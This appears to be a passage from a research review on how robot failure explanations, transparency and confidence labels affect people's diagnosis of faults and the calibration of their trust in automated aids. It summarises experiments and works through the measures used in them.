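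The published statistics for history are also hard to reconcile. The overall test on remedies found no significant effect (F = 1.38, p = 0.25). In an ordinary three-group analysis, that result limits the t value for any pair of groups to 1.66, but the published value for history against no explanation is 3.19. The overall test may have adjusted for context while the pairwise test did not. If so, history had little effect on remedies once context was taken into account.

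The exclusion of ten participants is less of a problem. It was based on answers they gave before seeing any explanation, so it should not have favoured one condition. It does limit the findings to people who cannot already diagnose these failures by looking.

### Repairing failures beside a real robot

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested similar messages with a physical robot and measured what people did rather than what they answered. A person put household objects on a table and a Baxter robot placed them on a shelf. There were four rounds of four objects, and the robot failed on nine of the 16. It could fail to *pick* an object up (because it did not fit the gripper), to *carry* it (because it was too heavy) or to *place* it (because the spot on the shelf was out of reach). At each failure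 it shook its head and spoke:

- *Low*: it named the failed action, as in "I can't place the object", and added "Place it for me".
- *Medium*: it also gave the cause, that the destination was out of its arm's reach, and asked the person to place the object for it.
- *High*: it also said that it could carry the object, and asked the person to place it on the part of the shelf that it could not reach.

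The analysis covers 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot, split into five groups of 11. Three groups each heard one level of explanation throughout. The other two started at the high level. One of these heard less step by step, until the robot was silent in the last round, and the other dropped directly to the low level. Including the group that stayed at the high level, 33 people heard that level in the first round.

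Everyone at the low and high levels resolved the first round's pick failure. A robot that closes its gripper beside a box and shakes its head hardly needs to explain itself. The other two kinds of failure gave less uniform results:

| Level | Carry failure resolved, round 1 | Place failure resolved, rounds 3 and 4 (groups with a constant level) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 11 people | 2 of 11 in both rounds |
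| Medium | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 in one round, 4 in the other |
| High | 32 of 33 | 8 of 11 in both rounds |

People who received more explanation were clearly more successful at resolving place failures. This was also true in the first round, where 61% of people resolved them with the high level of explanation and 18% with the low level (p = 0.034). Khanna and colleagues suspect that the people who did not resolve them understood that the robot could not place the object, but put it on the upper shelf instead of the lower one, where it belonged.

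History is therefore an unlikely reason for the improvement. Compared with the medium level, the high level added a statement of what the robot could still do and a more exact request. The phrase "the part of the shelf that I can't reach" tells people where the box goes, which they could not learn from hearing that the robot can carry a box. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these additions, but the more exact request addresses the mistake that people seem to have made.

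The poor result for carry failures at the medium level is harder to explain. It may be due to chance alone, since the low and medium groups differed by only three people, and everyone in the medium group resolved the carry failures in the later rounds. Khanna and colleagues take the result as a sign that extra information can hinder people when it does not point to a cause or a remedy, but the medium message did give the cause, the object's weight.

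An early full explanation seemed to help with later short ones. In round 3, the two groups that had started at the high level resolved 45% and 64% of place failures with only the low message, against 18% for the group that had never heard more. The difference was not statistically significant. When one of these groups then got only the head-shake in round 4, its success fell to 18%. (These figures assume that the published tables for rounds 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, because the text describes a fall where the tables show a rise.)

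After each round, participants answered eight questions about how understandable, complete and useful the explanations were, and their answers did not differ significantly between levels. People at the low level were about as satisfied as the rest, even though they failed to solve most of the place failures. Perhaps those who put a box on the wrong shelf thought they had solved the problem. A designer who relied on satisfaction alone would have had no reason to choose the message that worked.

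### Explanations that a model writes

Someone must already know the cause of a failure to write a message by hand. In their second study, Das and colleagues trained a small neural network to write the full message from the robot's state, including its distance from the object, its speed and the status of each action. They trained it on 60 simulated runs in the kitchen and tested it on 12 in an office. Ten versions of the network averaged 82% accuracy. They had particular trouble distinguishing between objects that were too far away and objects that were too close to others.

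The researchers then split 41 people into three groups, which received the best version's messages, hand-written messages or no messages. The network's messages clearly helped people name the cause of the office failures (p = 0.0005 against no explanation). The improvement on remedies fell just short of significance with the network's messages (p = 0.06) and just reached it with the hand-written ones (p = 0.038). Das and colleagues call the two kinds of message equally effective. They found no significant difference between them, but with 12 to 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. They had also picked the best network by its performance on the same office runs.

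Language models later replaced such purpose-built networks. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used a language model to explain failures from a summary of what a robot had seen, heard and done. The explanations went to a planning program that corrected the robot's plan, so they do not show how a person would have interpreted them. Two papers from January 2026 score the explanations themselves. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a system that draws on the robot's internal modules correctly explained every failure to locate an object and about 79% of errors in the robot's record of the state of the world. About 78% of its suggested remedies were right. A model that had only the camera image did considerably worse. For *HEXAR* (2026), three co-authors judged whether each explanation identified the root cause and whether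 it contained false statements, without knowing which system had written it. Neither evaluation measured whether an operator could use the explanations to diagnose or repair anything.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) also shows the advantage of internal data. It examines how much of a failure's cause a robot's sensors record. In simulation, Pathak and Krishna made a robot drop objects by weakening its grip or by making the objects heavier or more slippery. A simple classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from forces measured at the wrist and gripper, while the best classifier using camera images did so 55% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the simulator does not draw weight or friction, but a real camera would not show them directly either.

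Pathak and Krishna then asked six open vision-language models, which take both images and text, to diagnose failures from camera images. None did better than always guessing the most common cause, even for failures whose cause was visible, such as dim lighting. Some refused to answer in most cases. The researchers varied the order of the answer list for six combinations of model and failure type, and in three of them the refusals nearly vanished when "cannot be determined" moved from last to first. The models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. When the researchers added the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six models beat the guessing baseline. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better with images, though no model can read a weight from a picture that does not show it.

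A robot whose diagnosis is probably wrong may do better to ask for help than to explain the failure. Pathak and Krishna assign a penalty of 1 to a correct repair, an extra 10 to a wrong one and 3 to a question. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it has an average penalty of 11 − 10p. Asking has an average penalty of 6 − 1.5p if the answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. The robot should therefore ask when p is below 0.59. The answers came from a program that knew the true cause, so it remains open how well a bystander would answer.

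### What the operator already knows

The same explanation can be enough for one person and meaningless to another. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, measured this in a browser game where people help a robot by driving it, connecting its parts, fetching an object, or finding and then repairing it. Each participant acted on a single written request and could not ask questions. "Experts" saw reference information, such as labels on the parts, and "novices" did not, regardless of their actual experience.

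In the repair task, the parts had invented names such as "Vornak". Requests that used only the names succeeded with 89% of experts and 7% of novices. Requests that also described how the parts looked succeeded with 94% of experts and 58% of novices. The people who wrote the requests chose their own wording, so some of this difference may be due to clearer writers choosing to add descriptions. The result is still what one would expect in terms of bits, because a name identifies a part only to someone who can see the labels and gives anyone else no information about which part is meant.

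Ekpo and colleagues also had three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 24 requests, which 70 people tried to carry out. Experts succeeded in 73.9% of trials and novices in 57.5%. In all four tasks, novices did better with these requests than earlier novices had with human-written ones, but the researchers collected the two datasets separately and do not claim that the models write better requests. The experiment measures repair rather than diagnosis, because a participant can connect the right two parts without knowing why the robot stopped.

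### When the explanation is wrong

The models in that game received the correct task information, and Ekpo and colleagues report no trials with deliberately wrong requests. Das and colleagues used a network that could make mistakes, but did not separately analyse how people responded to its wrong messages. In the closest test, *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures* (2024), Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues showed 74 people videos of a Pepper robot failing at household tasks and then explaining itself through speech, a picture of what it had detected and a written plan. In some videos, parts of the explanation contradicted each other. The robot might say it could not find the television while its picture showed a box around the television.

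Agreement between the parts of an explanation significantly affected whether people believed it was correct and sufficient (p < 0.001 for both), but not whether they thought something had gone wrong. Pramanick and colleagues asked about these beliefs but did not score whether participants had found the true cause, so the study does not show how often a wrong explanation leads to a wrong diagnosis. The contradictions in the study were also visible on the screen, and an operator would get no such warning from a wrong explanation whose parts all agree.

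Suppose the milk is equally likely to be hidden or absent, and the robot reports the right one 80% of the time. Its message then removes only 0.28 bits of uncertainty, while a message that was always correct would remove one bit. An owner who doesn't know the error rate will take the question as settled. This does little harm when the fault is external, because she can look behind the cereal box. But if the robot wrongly reports a motor fault, she can't check by looking, and she may pay for a repair that changes nothing. Messages about internal faults should therefore include the evidence for the stated cause, such as the command sent to the motor and the movement that followed, so that she or a repairer can test it.

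## How information makes trust appropriate

On most mornings the milk robot works and its owner has no fault to diagnose, but she still has to decide beforehand whether to rely on it for her father's breakfast. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or events too unpredictable, for anyone to understand it completely. Depending on the information she gets, her trust can move closer to what the robot can do or further from it.

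### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a system:

- *Performance* is what the system does and how well, now and in the past. The robot's record of 58 mornings in 60 is an example.
- *Process* is how the system works and whether that method suits the situation. The robot finds the carton with a camera, so it needs light.
- *Purpose* is what the designers built the system for, and whether the operator is using it for that. They meant the robot to carry groceries, not pans of hot soup.

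The robot's record is a good guide to how it will perform on similar mornings. If the owner moves the milk to a windowless pantry, the 58 successes are little help, but she can expect trouble because she knows the robot needs light. Knowing the robot's purpose helps when she has no record and doesn't understand its method, such as on the first day.

Lee and See adapted these categories from research on trust between people, where the counterparts are ability, integrity and benevolence. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) explain in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* that trust in machines develops in a different order. People usually watch a stranger's behaviour first and come to believe in her good intentions later. With a machine, they tend to assume from the start that its designers meant well and that it works almost perfectly, and their trust drops when they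 see it make mistakes. A new owner may therefore need the record of failures most in the first weeks, when she has seen none herself.

Experienced operators may base their trust more on process. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed rail signallers in four British control centres and compared their activity with their answers to a trust questionnaire. The signallers supervised software that sets routes for trains without showing which route it will set next. Laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on reliability and competence, but in this study understanding was the strongest dimension. One likely reason is that railways use only highly reliable signalling software, so signallers disagree little about its reliability. The questionnaire measured how much the signallers trusted the software, but could not show whether that amount of trust was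 appropriate.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to judge whether trust is appropriate. One is *calibration*. The owner's trust is calibrated if she expects the robot to succeed on 97% of mornings, which is its actual success rate.

*Resolution* is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose wear reduces the robot's success rate to 70%, but the owner's expectation falls only to 93%. Her trust has fallen much less than the robot's capability, so the resolution is poor.

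*Specificity* is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or time. If 20 of the 60 mornings were dark, the robot succeeded on 18 of those and on all 40 light ones. An owner who expects 97% every morning is right on average, but she trusts the robot slightly too little in daylight and too much in the dark. She may still distinguish between functions, trusting it with cartons but not with wine glasses.

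When trust does not fit a system, people may rely on the system where they should not, which Lee and See call *misuse*, or reject help it could have given, which they call *disuse*. Both terms treat reliance as a choice to use the automation or not. Lee and See acknowledge that this is a simplification, since people often rely on a system to some degree.

### Information about the system and about the case

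The robot's track record and known limits are information about the system in general, while its reasons for an action and its confidence in that action are information about the particular case. A known limit can also become information about the case when the operator can see whether it applies, as when the owner looks out of the window to check whether it is still dark.

People do not always use information about a system's reliability to decide when to rely on it, even when a display makes this easy. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) analysed the choices of 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. An indicator always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. After several checkpoints, a thunderstorm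 began and the automatic inspection's reliability fell from 90% to 50%. People who examined the pictures themselves were still right about 86% of the time.

The 28 participants who had only the indicator inspected 15% of the pictures themselves before the storm and 22% during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Four other groups also received a cue when they kept choosing automatic inspection in the storm. The most effective cue was a text balloon warning that the choice might not be a good idea. The 29 people who received it inspected 17% of the pictures themselves before the storm and 63% during it.

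They also detected potholes better. Okamura and Yamada measured this with d′ ("d-prime"), which indicates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart and is zero at chance. During the storm, d′ was 0.92 with the text balloon and 0.38 with the indicator alone. Accuracy was 72% and 60% respectively, but it did not differ significantly across the five groups.

Unlike the indicator, the balloon appeared just after the participant had made a doubtful choice, and it referred to that choice. Some participants may have obeyed it without revising their opinion of the drone. The program could also warn them at the right time because the researchers had set the drone's reliability and had good reason to expect that people would do better. Outside a simulation, a designer would have to estimate both the drone's reliability and how well people would do.

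### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Many automated aids recommend an action that the operator then accepts or rejects. To assess the operator's reliance on the aid, a researcher has to count right and wrong recommendations separately.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts it | Appropriate reliance (share h) | Misuse (share f) |
| The operator rejects it | Disuse (share 1 − h) | Appropriate rejection (share 1 − f) |

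Here h is the share of right advice that she accepts, and f is the share of wrong advice that she accepts. If r is the aid's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are right, then

overall acceptance = rh + (1 − r)f

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that when there are only two options, she can decide correctly only by accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice. Her share of correct decisions is therefore rh + (1 − r)(1 − f).

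A hypothetical aid recommends one of two options and is right 90% of the time. Its designer tries two new displays. In the table, d′ measures how well operators separate right advice from wrong. It equals z(h) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve.

| | h | f | Overall acceptance | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.85 | 0.40 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 1.29 |
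| Display A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 93.5% | 87.5% | 0.80 |
| Display B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 80.2% | 88.2% | 2.46 |

Display A makes operators worse at telling right advice from wrong, and Display B makes them much better at it. A designer who measured only acceptance would still prefer Display A and conclude that Display B had no effect. Acceptance hardly changes with Display B because operators accept slightly more of the right advice, which is common, and far less of the wrong advice, which is rare.

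Operators could achieve Display A's results without any new information. If they accepted two recommendations out of three without checking them and treated the rest as they did at baseline, h would be 0.95 and f would be 0.80. A persuasive explanation with no content could have this effect.

Counting correct decisions does not solve the problem, because Displays A and B score almost the same, and an operator who accepted everything would beat both, with 90% correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may do well with an accurate system merely by complying with it. The paper uses "appropriate reliance" only when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

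Whether it is worth trying to tell right recommendations from wrong ones depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An operator who accepts all of 1,000 recommendations follows 100 wrong ones. With Display B, she follows 10 wrong ones and rejects 108 right ones. Display B is therefore better than accepting everything if following a wrong recommendation does more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For Display A, the harm must be more than 2.25 times as great. In aviation or medicine, following a wrong recommendation may be many times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

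A track record can help an operator decide whether to use an aid, but to discriminate between right and wrong advice she needs information that varies from case to case. If she knows only that the aid is right 90% of the time, she has no way to tell which recommendations are wrong, so h and f in the formula must be equal. If she matched her reliance to the record by accepting a random 90% of recommendations, she would be correct 82% of the time, which is worse than accepting them all.

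A researcher also has to distinguish reliance from coincidental agreement, because an operator may have reached the same answer without the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. For datasets without first answers, the researchers used a control group that had no AI. If 40% of the control group disagreed with a recommendation and 10% of the advised group did, the advice would have changed the decisions of about three in four of the people who might otherwise have disagreed.

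### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Two Australian experiments separately measured how people responded to right and wrong advice. Participants chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission by comparing travel time, fuel consumption, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and hazards on each route, such as storms. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, but it sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated its effect.

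Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, divided 193 people into four groups, each of which completed 120 missions. The Recommender was either 65% or 90% reliable. The transparency conditions broadly followed the SAT model, which defines levels of transparency. With medium transparency, participants saw the Recommender's final score for each vehicle on each criterion. With high transparency, they also saw a graph of which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the map showed a storm on a vehicle's route and the graph had no matching symbol, the participant had direct evidence of an error.

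High transparency raised the score for accepting right advice from 0.88 to 0.94 and cut the time for correct decisions from 18 seconds to 13.5. People were worse at accepting right advice from an unreliable Recommender when transparency was medium, but reliability made no significant difference when transparency was high. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that high transparency removed the extra disuse that comes with unreliable automation.

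However, their score is stricter than h, because participants had to both accept the right vehicle and correctly judge whether the information behind the advice was accurate. Someone who chose the right vehicle but misjudged the information scored a miss, even though she had not rejected the advice. Some of what the researchers call disuse may therefore be poor fault detection.

High transparency did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice. With high transparency, people rejected wrong advice 76% of the time when the Recommender was 65% reliable and 65% of the time when it was 90% reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked the more reliable Recommender less closely, but they did not record where participants looked. With medium transparency, reliability made no significant difference, and people rejected 67% of the more reliable Recommender's wrong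 advice. The effect of reliability did not differ significantly between the two transparency levels (p = 0.12), so the evidence for any difference between them is weak. Participants with the more reliable Recommender also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations each, so their individual rejection rates were imprecise.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, repeated the comparison with 131 students and a Recommender that was 75% reliable. Each student completed 100 missions with low transparency, which showed only how the Recommender weighted the criteria, and 100 with high transparency. These are the results for the 64 students who received no information about the Recommender's confidence:

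| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (h) | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted (f) | 28% | 27% |
| Overall acceptance, from the formula | 71% | 75% |
| Correct decisions, from the formula | 82% | 86% |

In 100 missions, the average student accepted about 68 of the 75 right recommendations with high transparency and 64 with low transparency, and about seven of the 25 wrong ones in either case. Students therefore discriminated better between right and wrong recommendations with high transparency, but only because they accepted more of the right ones.

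Tatasciore and colleagues also report a stronger bias towards agreeing with the aid, and warn that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice. It did not do so in their experiment, since f stayed the same. Their measure of bias combines h and f, so it can rise when people accept more right advice but treat wrong advice as before. They also describe a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues that supports the warning better. In it, people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

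The aid itself may have added little accuracy. During practice without it, the same 64 students chose the right vehicle 84% of the time, about as often as they later did with the aid at low transparency. They decided faster with the aid, but by then they had also had more practice.

### Showing how confident the aid is

An aid's confidence in a recommendation is information about the case, and it takes less time to read than reasons. Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels on the other 67 students. Each recommendation carried the label "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the students learned in training that the Recommender was right 90% of the time with the first label and 60% with the second. The labels were accurate because the researchers had assigned them to match those rates exactly.

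Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who did not, although they clearly used them:

| Label | Right advice accepted (h) | Wrong advice accepted (f) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 36% | 1.80 |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 26% | 1.87 |

The lower-confidence label made students reject more recommendations, both right and wrong, take longer and report a higher workload. It did not significantly change d′, which measures how well they told right recommendations from wrong ones. The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt students to study the Recommender's reasoning and find its mistakes, but high transparency did not change the effect of the labels.

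One reason may be that the label seldom gave people a reason to decide differently. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, a person with no other evidence should accept advice that is more likely right than wrong, even if it is right only 60% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. The pilots who saw the aid's confidence followed less of the wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability, but some rejected all the low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

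The stakes also affect whether a confidence label is useful. If following wrong advice costs k times as much as rejecting right advice, the operator should accept only when the probability that the advice is right exceeds

k / (k + 1)

With k = 4, the threshold is 80%, so the operator could reject an output labeled 60% and accept one labeled 90%. This works only if the percentages are accurate. Pathak and Krishna tested vision-language models on robot failures and found that the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether their answers were right, so an operator would gain nothing by following it.

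### Pilots with a diversion planner

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and no professional experience of the task. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), Sadler, Battiste and colleagues studied 12 airline pilots at a NASA research centre. The pilots acted as ground operators who had to find alternative airports for aircraft that could not land at their destinations. Each pilot worked under time pressure through six scenarios of six aircraft each, using a NASA tool called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner.

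The planner recommended a runway for each aircraft with one of three levels of disclosure:

- *Baseline*: the airport, runway, approach and distance.
- *Value*: also the probability of landing successfully at the first attempt, such as 55%.
- *Logic*: also the reasons for that figure, such as conditions on the route or at the runway.

Pilots' trust ratings rose with transparency and were highest with Logic. Pilots also looked less often at the weather broadcast or approach chart behind a recommendation, doing so 62% to 65% of the time at Baseline but 28% to 44% of the time with Value or Logic (p = 0.015).

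They were more selective about looking for other airports. When the recommended landing was low-risk, they explored alternatives in 74% of cases at Baseline, 38% with Value and 37% with Logic. When it was high-risk, they explored alternatives in about three-quarters of cases at every level. The probability of success apparently helped them decide where to spend their time. Adding the reasons did not clearly change how often they checked or explored, even though trust ratings were highest with the reasons.

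The study's abstract implies that pilots agreed with the planner more often when it was more transparent, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Agreement was already between 73% and 95%, and with 12 pilots the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A more serious limit is that the planner always recommended the runway it had calculated to be best, so the pilots had no wrong advice to reject. In the formula, r was 1 and overall acceptance was equal to h. Checking less was efficient in these scenarios, but it could have let an error through if the planner had overlooked a closed runway. Sadler and colleagues showed that transparency can raise trust and reduce checking among professionals, but they could not show that it made trust more appropriate.

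### Asking people whether their trust is appropriate

It would be much easier to ask operators whether they trust a system the right amount. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each about one AI system of their choice. To measure calibration, Rehman asked whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. One item was "I rely on the system appropriately".

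People who trusted their system more also considered their trust better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.63. Those who considered it better calibrated reported relying on the system more (0.60). But trust is calibrated when it matches how well a system performs, and Rehman's survey did not measure the systems' performance or record which ones people had chosen.

In the survey, higher trust tended to go with higher calibration scores. This is a reason to doubt the scores, because someone who trusts a system far too much should do badly on a real test of calibration. Rehman acknowledges that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in that trust, even when it is excessive. He advises organisations not to rely on such self-assessments, and suggests showing users cases in which the AI was wrong.

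An operator using Display A could honestly give herself a high score even though she accepts eight of every ten wrong recommendations, because she has no reason to think those decisions were mistakes unless someone tells her afterwards. Participants in both vehicle experiments received feedback after every mission, but many operators at work do not.

General trust ratings are not a reliable substitute for measuring how well people judge advice. In the 2024 experiment, high transparency improved students' ability to tell right advice from wrong and raised their trust. In the 2023 experiment, it helped people accept right advice but changed neither their trust nor their confidence in their correct decisions. Trust ratings alone would have missed that benefit.

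Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from participants' choices. They classed a participant as over-trusting when she repeatedly chose automatic inspection even though manual inspection was more likely to be right. This method requires estimating how well the participant and the machine perform, but not how she feels about either.

Measuring f directly requires wrong advice, which a reliable system rarely gives. In 100 decisions with a 90% reliable aid, an operator sees about ten wrong recommendations. If her true rate of accepting them is 40%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere between 10% and 70%. A trainer could add wrong recommendations, but that would lower the reliability the operator experiences. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people using a high-transparency aid rejected more of the wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, so an operator in a test with added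 errors may appear more careful than she usually is.

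## Where information serves one purpose and not the other

People can come to trust a system more without getting better at finding its faults. They can also see more of a system's workings and catch fewer of its mistakes. Most of these findings come from experiments with pre-2023 machine-learning models (regressions, rule lists and image classifiers), so they are better evidence about how people read explanations than about current systems.

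### Reasons with no content

Suppose the milk robot stops at the table and announces that it has not picked up the milk because its program chose to stop. This sounds like a reason, but it is equally true whether the camera has failed or a cereal box is in the way, so it gives no information about the fault.

Psychologists had found that people are more likely to comply with a request that comes with a justification, even one that conveys no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect with a prototype that gave nutrition advice. They divided 30 people into three groups, which received no explanation, a real explanation or a *placebic* one, meaning one without content. They concluded that placebic explanations may produce about as much reported trust as real ones. With so few people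 in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust between the two kinds of explanation.

Later results are mixed. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) reports an online experiment in which 162 people used an unreliable system for a task whose answers they could hardly judge. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust significantly higher than those who saw only the predictions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Such explanations, which language models can now write fluently for any output, may be more persuasive when people have no opinion of their own,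 but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

### An apology from a robot

A robot can also gain trust through its manner. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) had 21 people make an omelette with a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot and then chose one as kitchen assistant.

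| Version | Behaviour | Average trust (1 to 5) | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent, dropped nothing | 2.57 | 6 people |
| B | Silent, dropped an egg and tried another way of handing it over | 2.00 | Nobody |
| C | As B, but spoke, looked sad and apologised | 2.66 | 15 people |

B and C dropped the same number of eggs, but people trusted C significantly more than B (p = 0.008). They trusted C about as much as A, which made no mistakes. In Lee and See's terms, this is poor resolution, because trust did not fall with the drop in reliability. With 21 participants, the study could have missed a small difference between A and C.

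Some of what C said was useful. C asked whether people were ready for the egg, so they knew when to hold out a hand, and warned them that it would try a different handover. But they could not tell from "I'm sorry" whether a weak grip or a badly timed release had caused the drop. Hamacher and colleagues did not ask anyone to diagnose it. They also introduced the speech, questions, facial expression and apology together, so the experiment cannot show how much the apology contributed.

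At the end, robot C asked whether it had got the job. One woman answered "maybe", which the robot did not recognise, so she said yes, but she later chose A on the questionnaire. She explained that she had felt uncomfortable and could only answer yes or no. If a designer had let an expressive robot collect its own trust ratings, her yes would have been counted as approval.

### An explanation that hides the fault

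An explanation can describe a system's outputs almost perfectly and still hide what is wrong with the system. Lakkaraju and Bastani demonstrated this in *How do I fool you?* (2019) with a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. Because the model was a list of if-then rules, they could show some students the model itself and others one of three explanations of it. They asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

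| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

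The agreement column gives *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the explanation and the model give the same output. An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still use different features from the model. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0 and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0, so they always agree.

The milk robot could produce the same problem by accident. Suppose the kitchen is dark before seven and light afterwards for two months, and the robot fails only in the dark. The rule "it fails before seven" would then fit every morning. The owner could safely plan breakfast around that rule until the season changed, but a repairer might search the robot's scheduling software for a fault that is in its camera.

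Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately left race and gender out of the misleading explanations, so their study shows what a dishonest supplier could do. It does not measure how often ordinary explanation tools mislead people. In a follow-up, six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. These students already suspected that it used race and gender, so they knew what to ask.

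### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

An accurate view of the whole model can also hinder people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results.

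The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its multipliers (the "clear" model) and others saw only its predictions (the "black box"). All participants saw the same apartments with all eight features listed. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions, with one exception, so differences in people's estimates came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

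The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, whose bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the predicted price. They then checked how far people departed from this inflated prediction.

| Experiment | People | What was particular to it | Did people correct the clear model less than the black box? |
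|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, closer to the US median | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Shorter version of experiment 1 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

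People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed it about as closely as others followed the eight-feature black box. They understood the model better but did not rely on it more wisely, since h in the acceptance formula stayed about the same while f rose.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload was responsible, because people occupied with the multipliers overlooked the strange layout. The effect of the warning fits this, and so does experiment 3, where people had to look at each apartment before they saw any multipliers. But overload should be worse with eight multipliers than with two, and in the first experiments the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake. Experiment 4 used only the two-feature model and still produced the effect. Two numbers are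 hardly an overload, so distraction may be a better description. The experiments measured estimates rather than attention, so they cannot distinguish overload from distraction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that they designed the odd apartments by reading the model's multipliers and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. Someone debugging the model therefore needs the numbers that distract someone pricing one apartment. The researchers propose hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, and alerting the user to unusual cases. They tested only alerts they had written themselves for apartments they knew to be strange, whereas a working system would have to recognise such cases on its own.

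### Faults that nobody has thought of

The researchers could find the fault by reading the regression because it had few parts, each with a name. An image classifier has millions of unnamed parts, so engineers use separate tools to explain it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether these tools reveal a fault the engineer does not already suspect.

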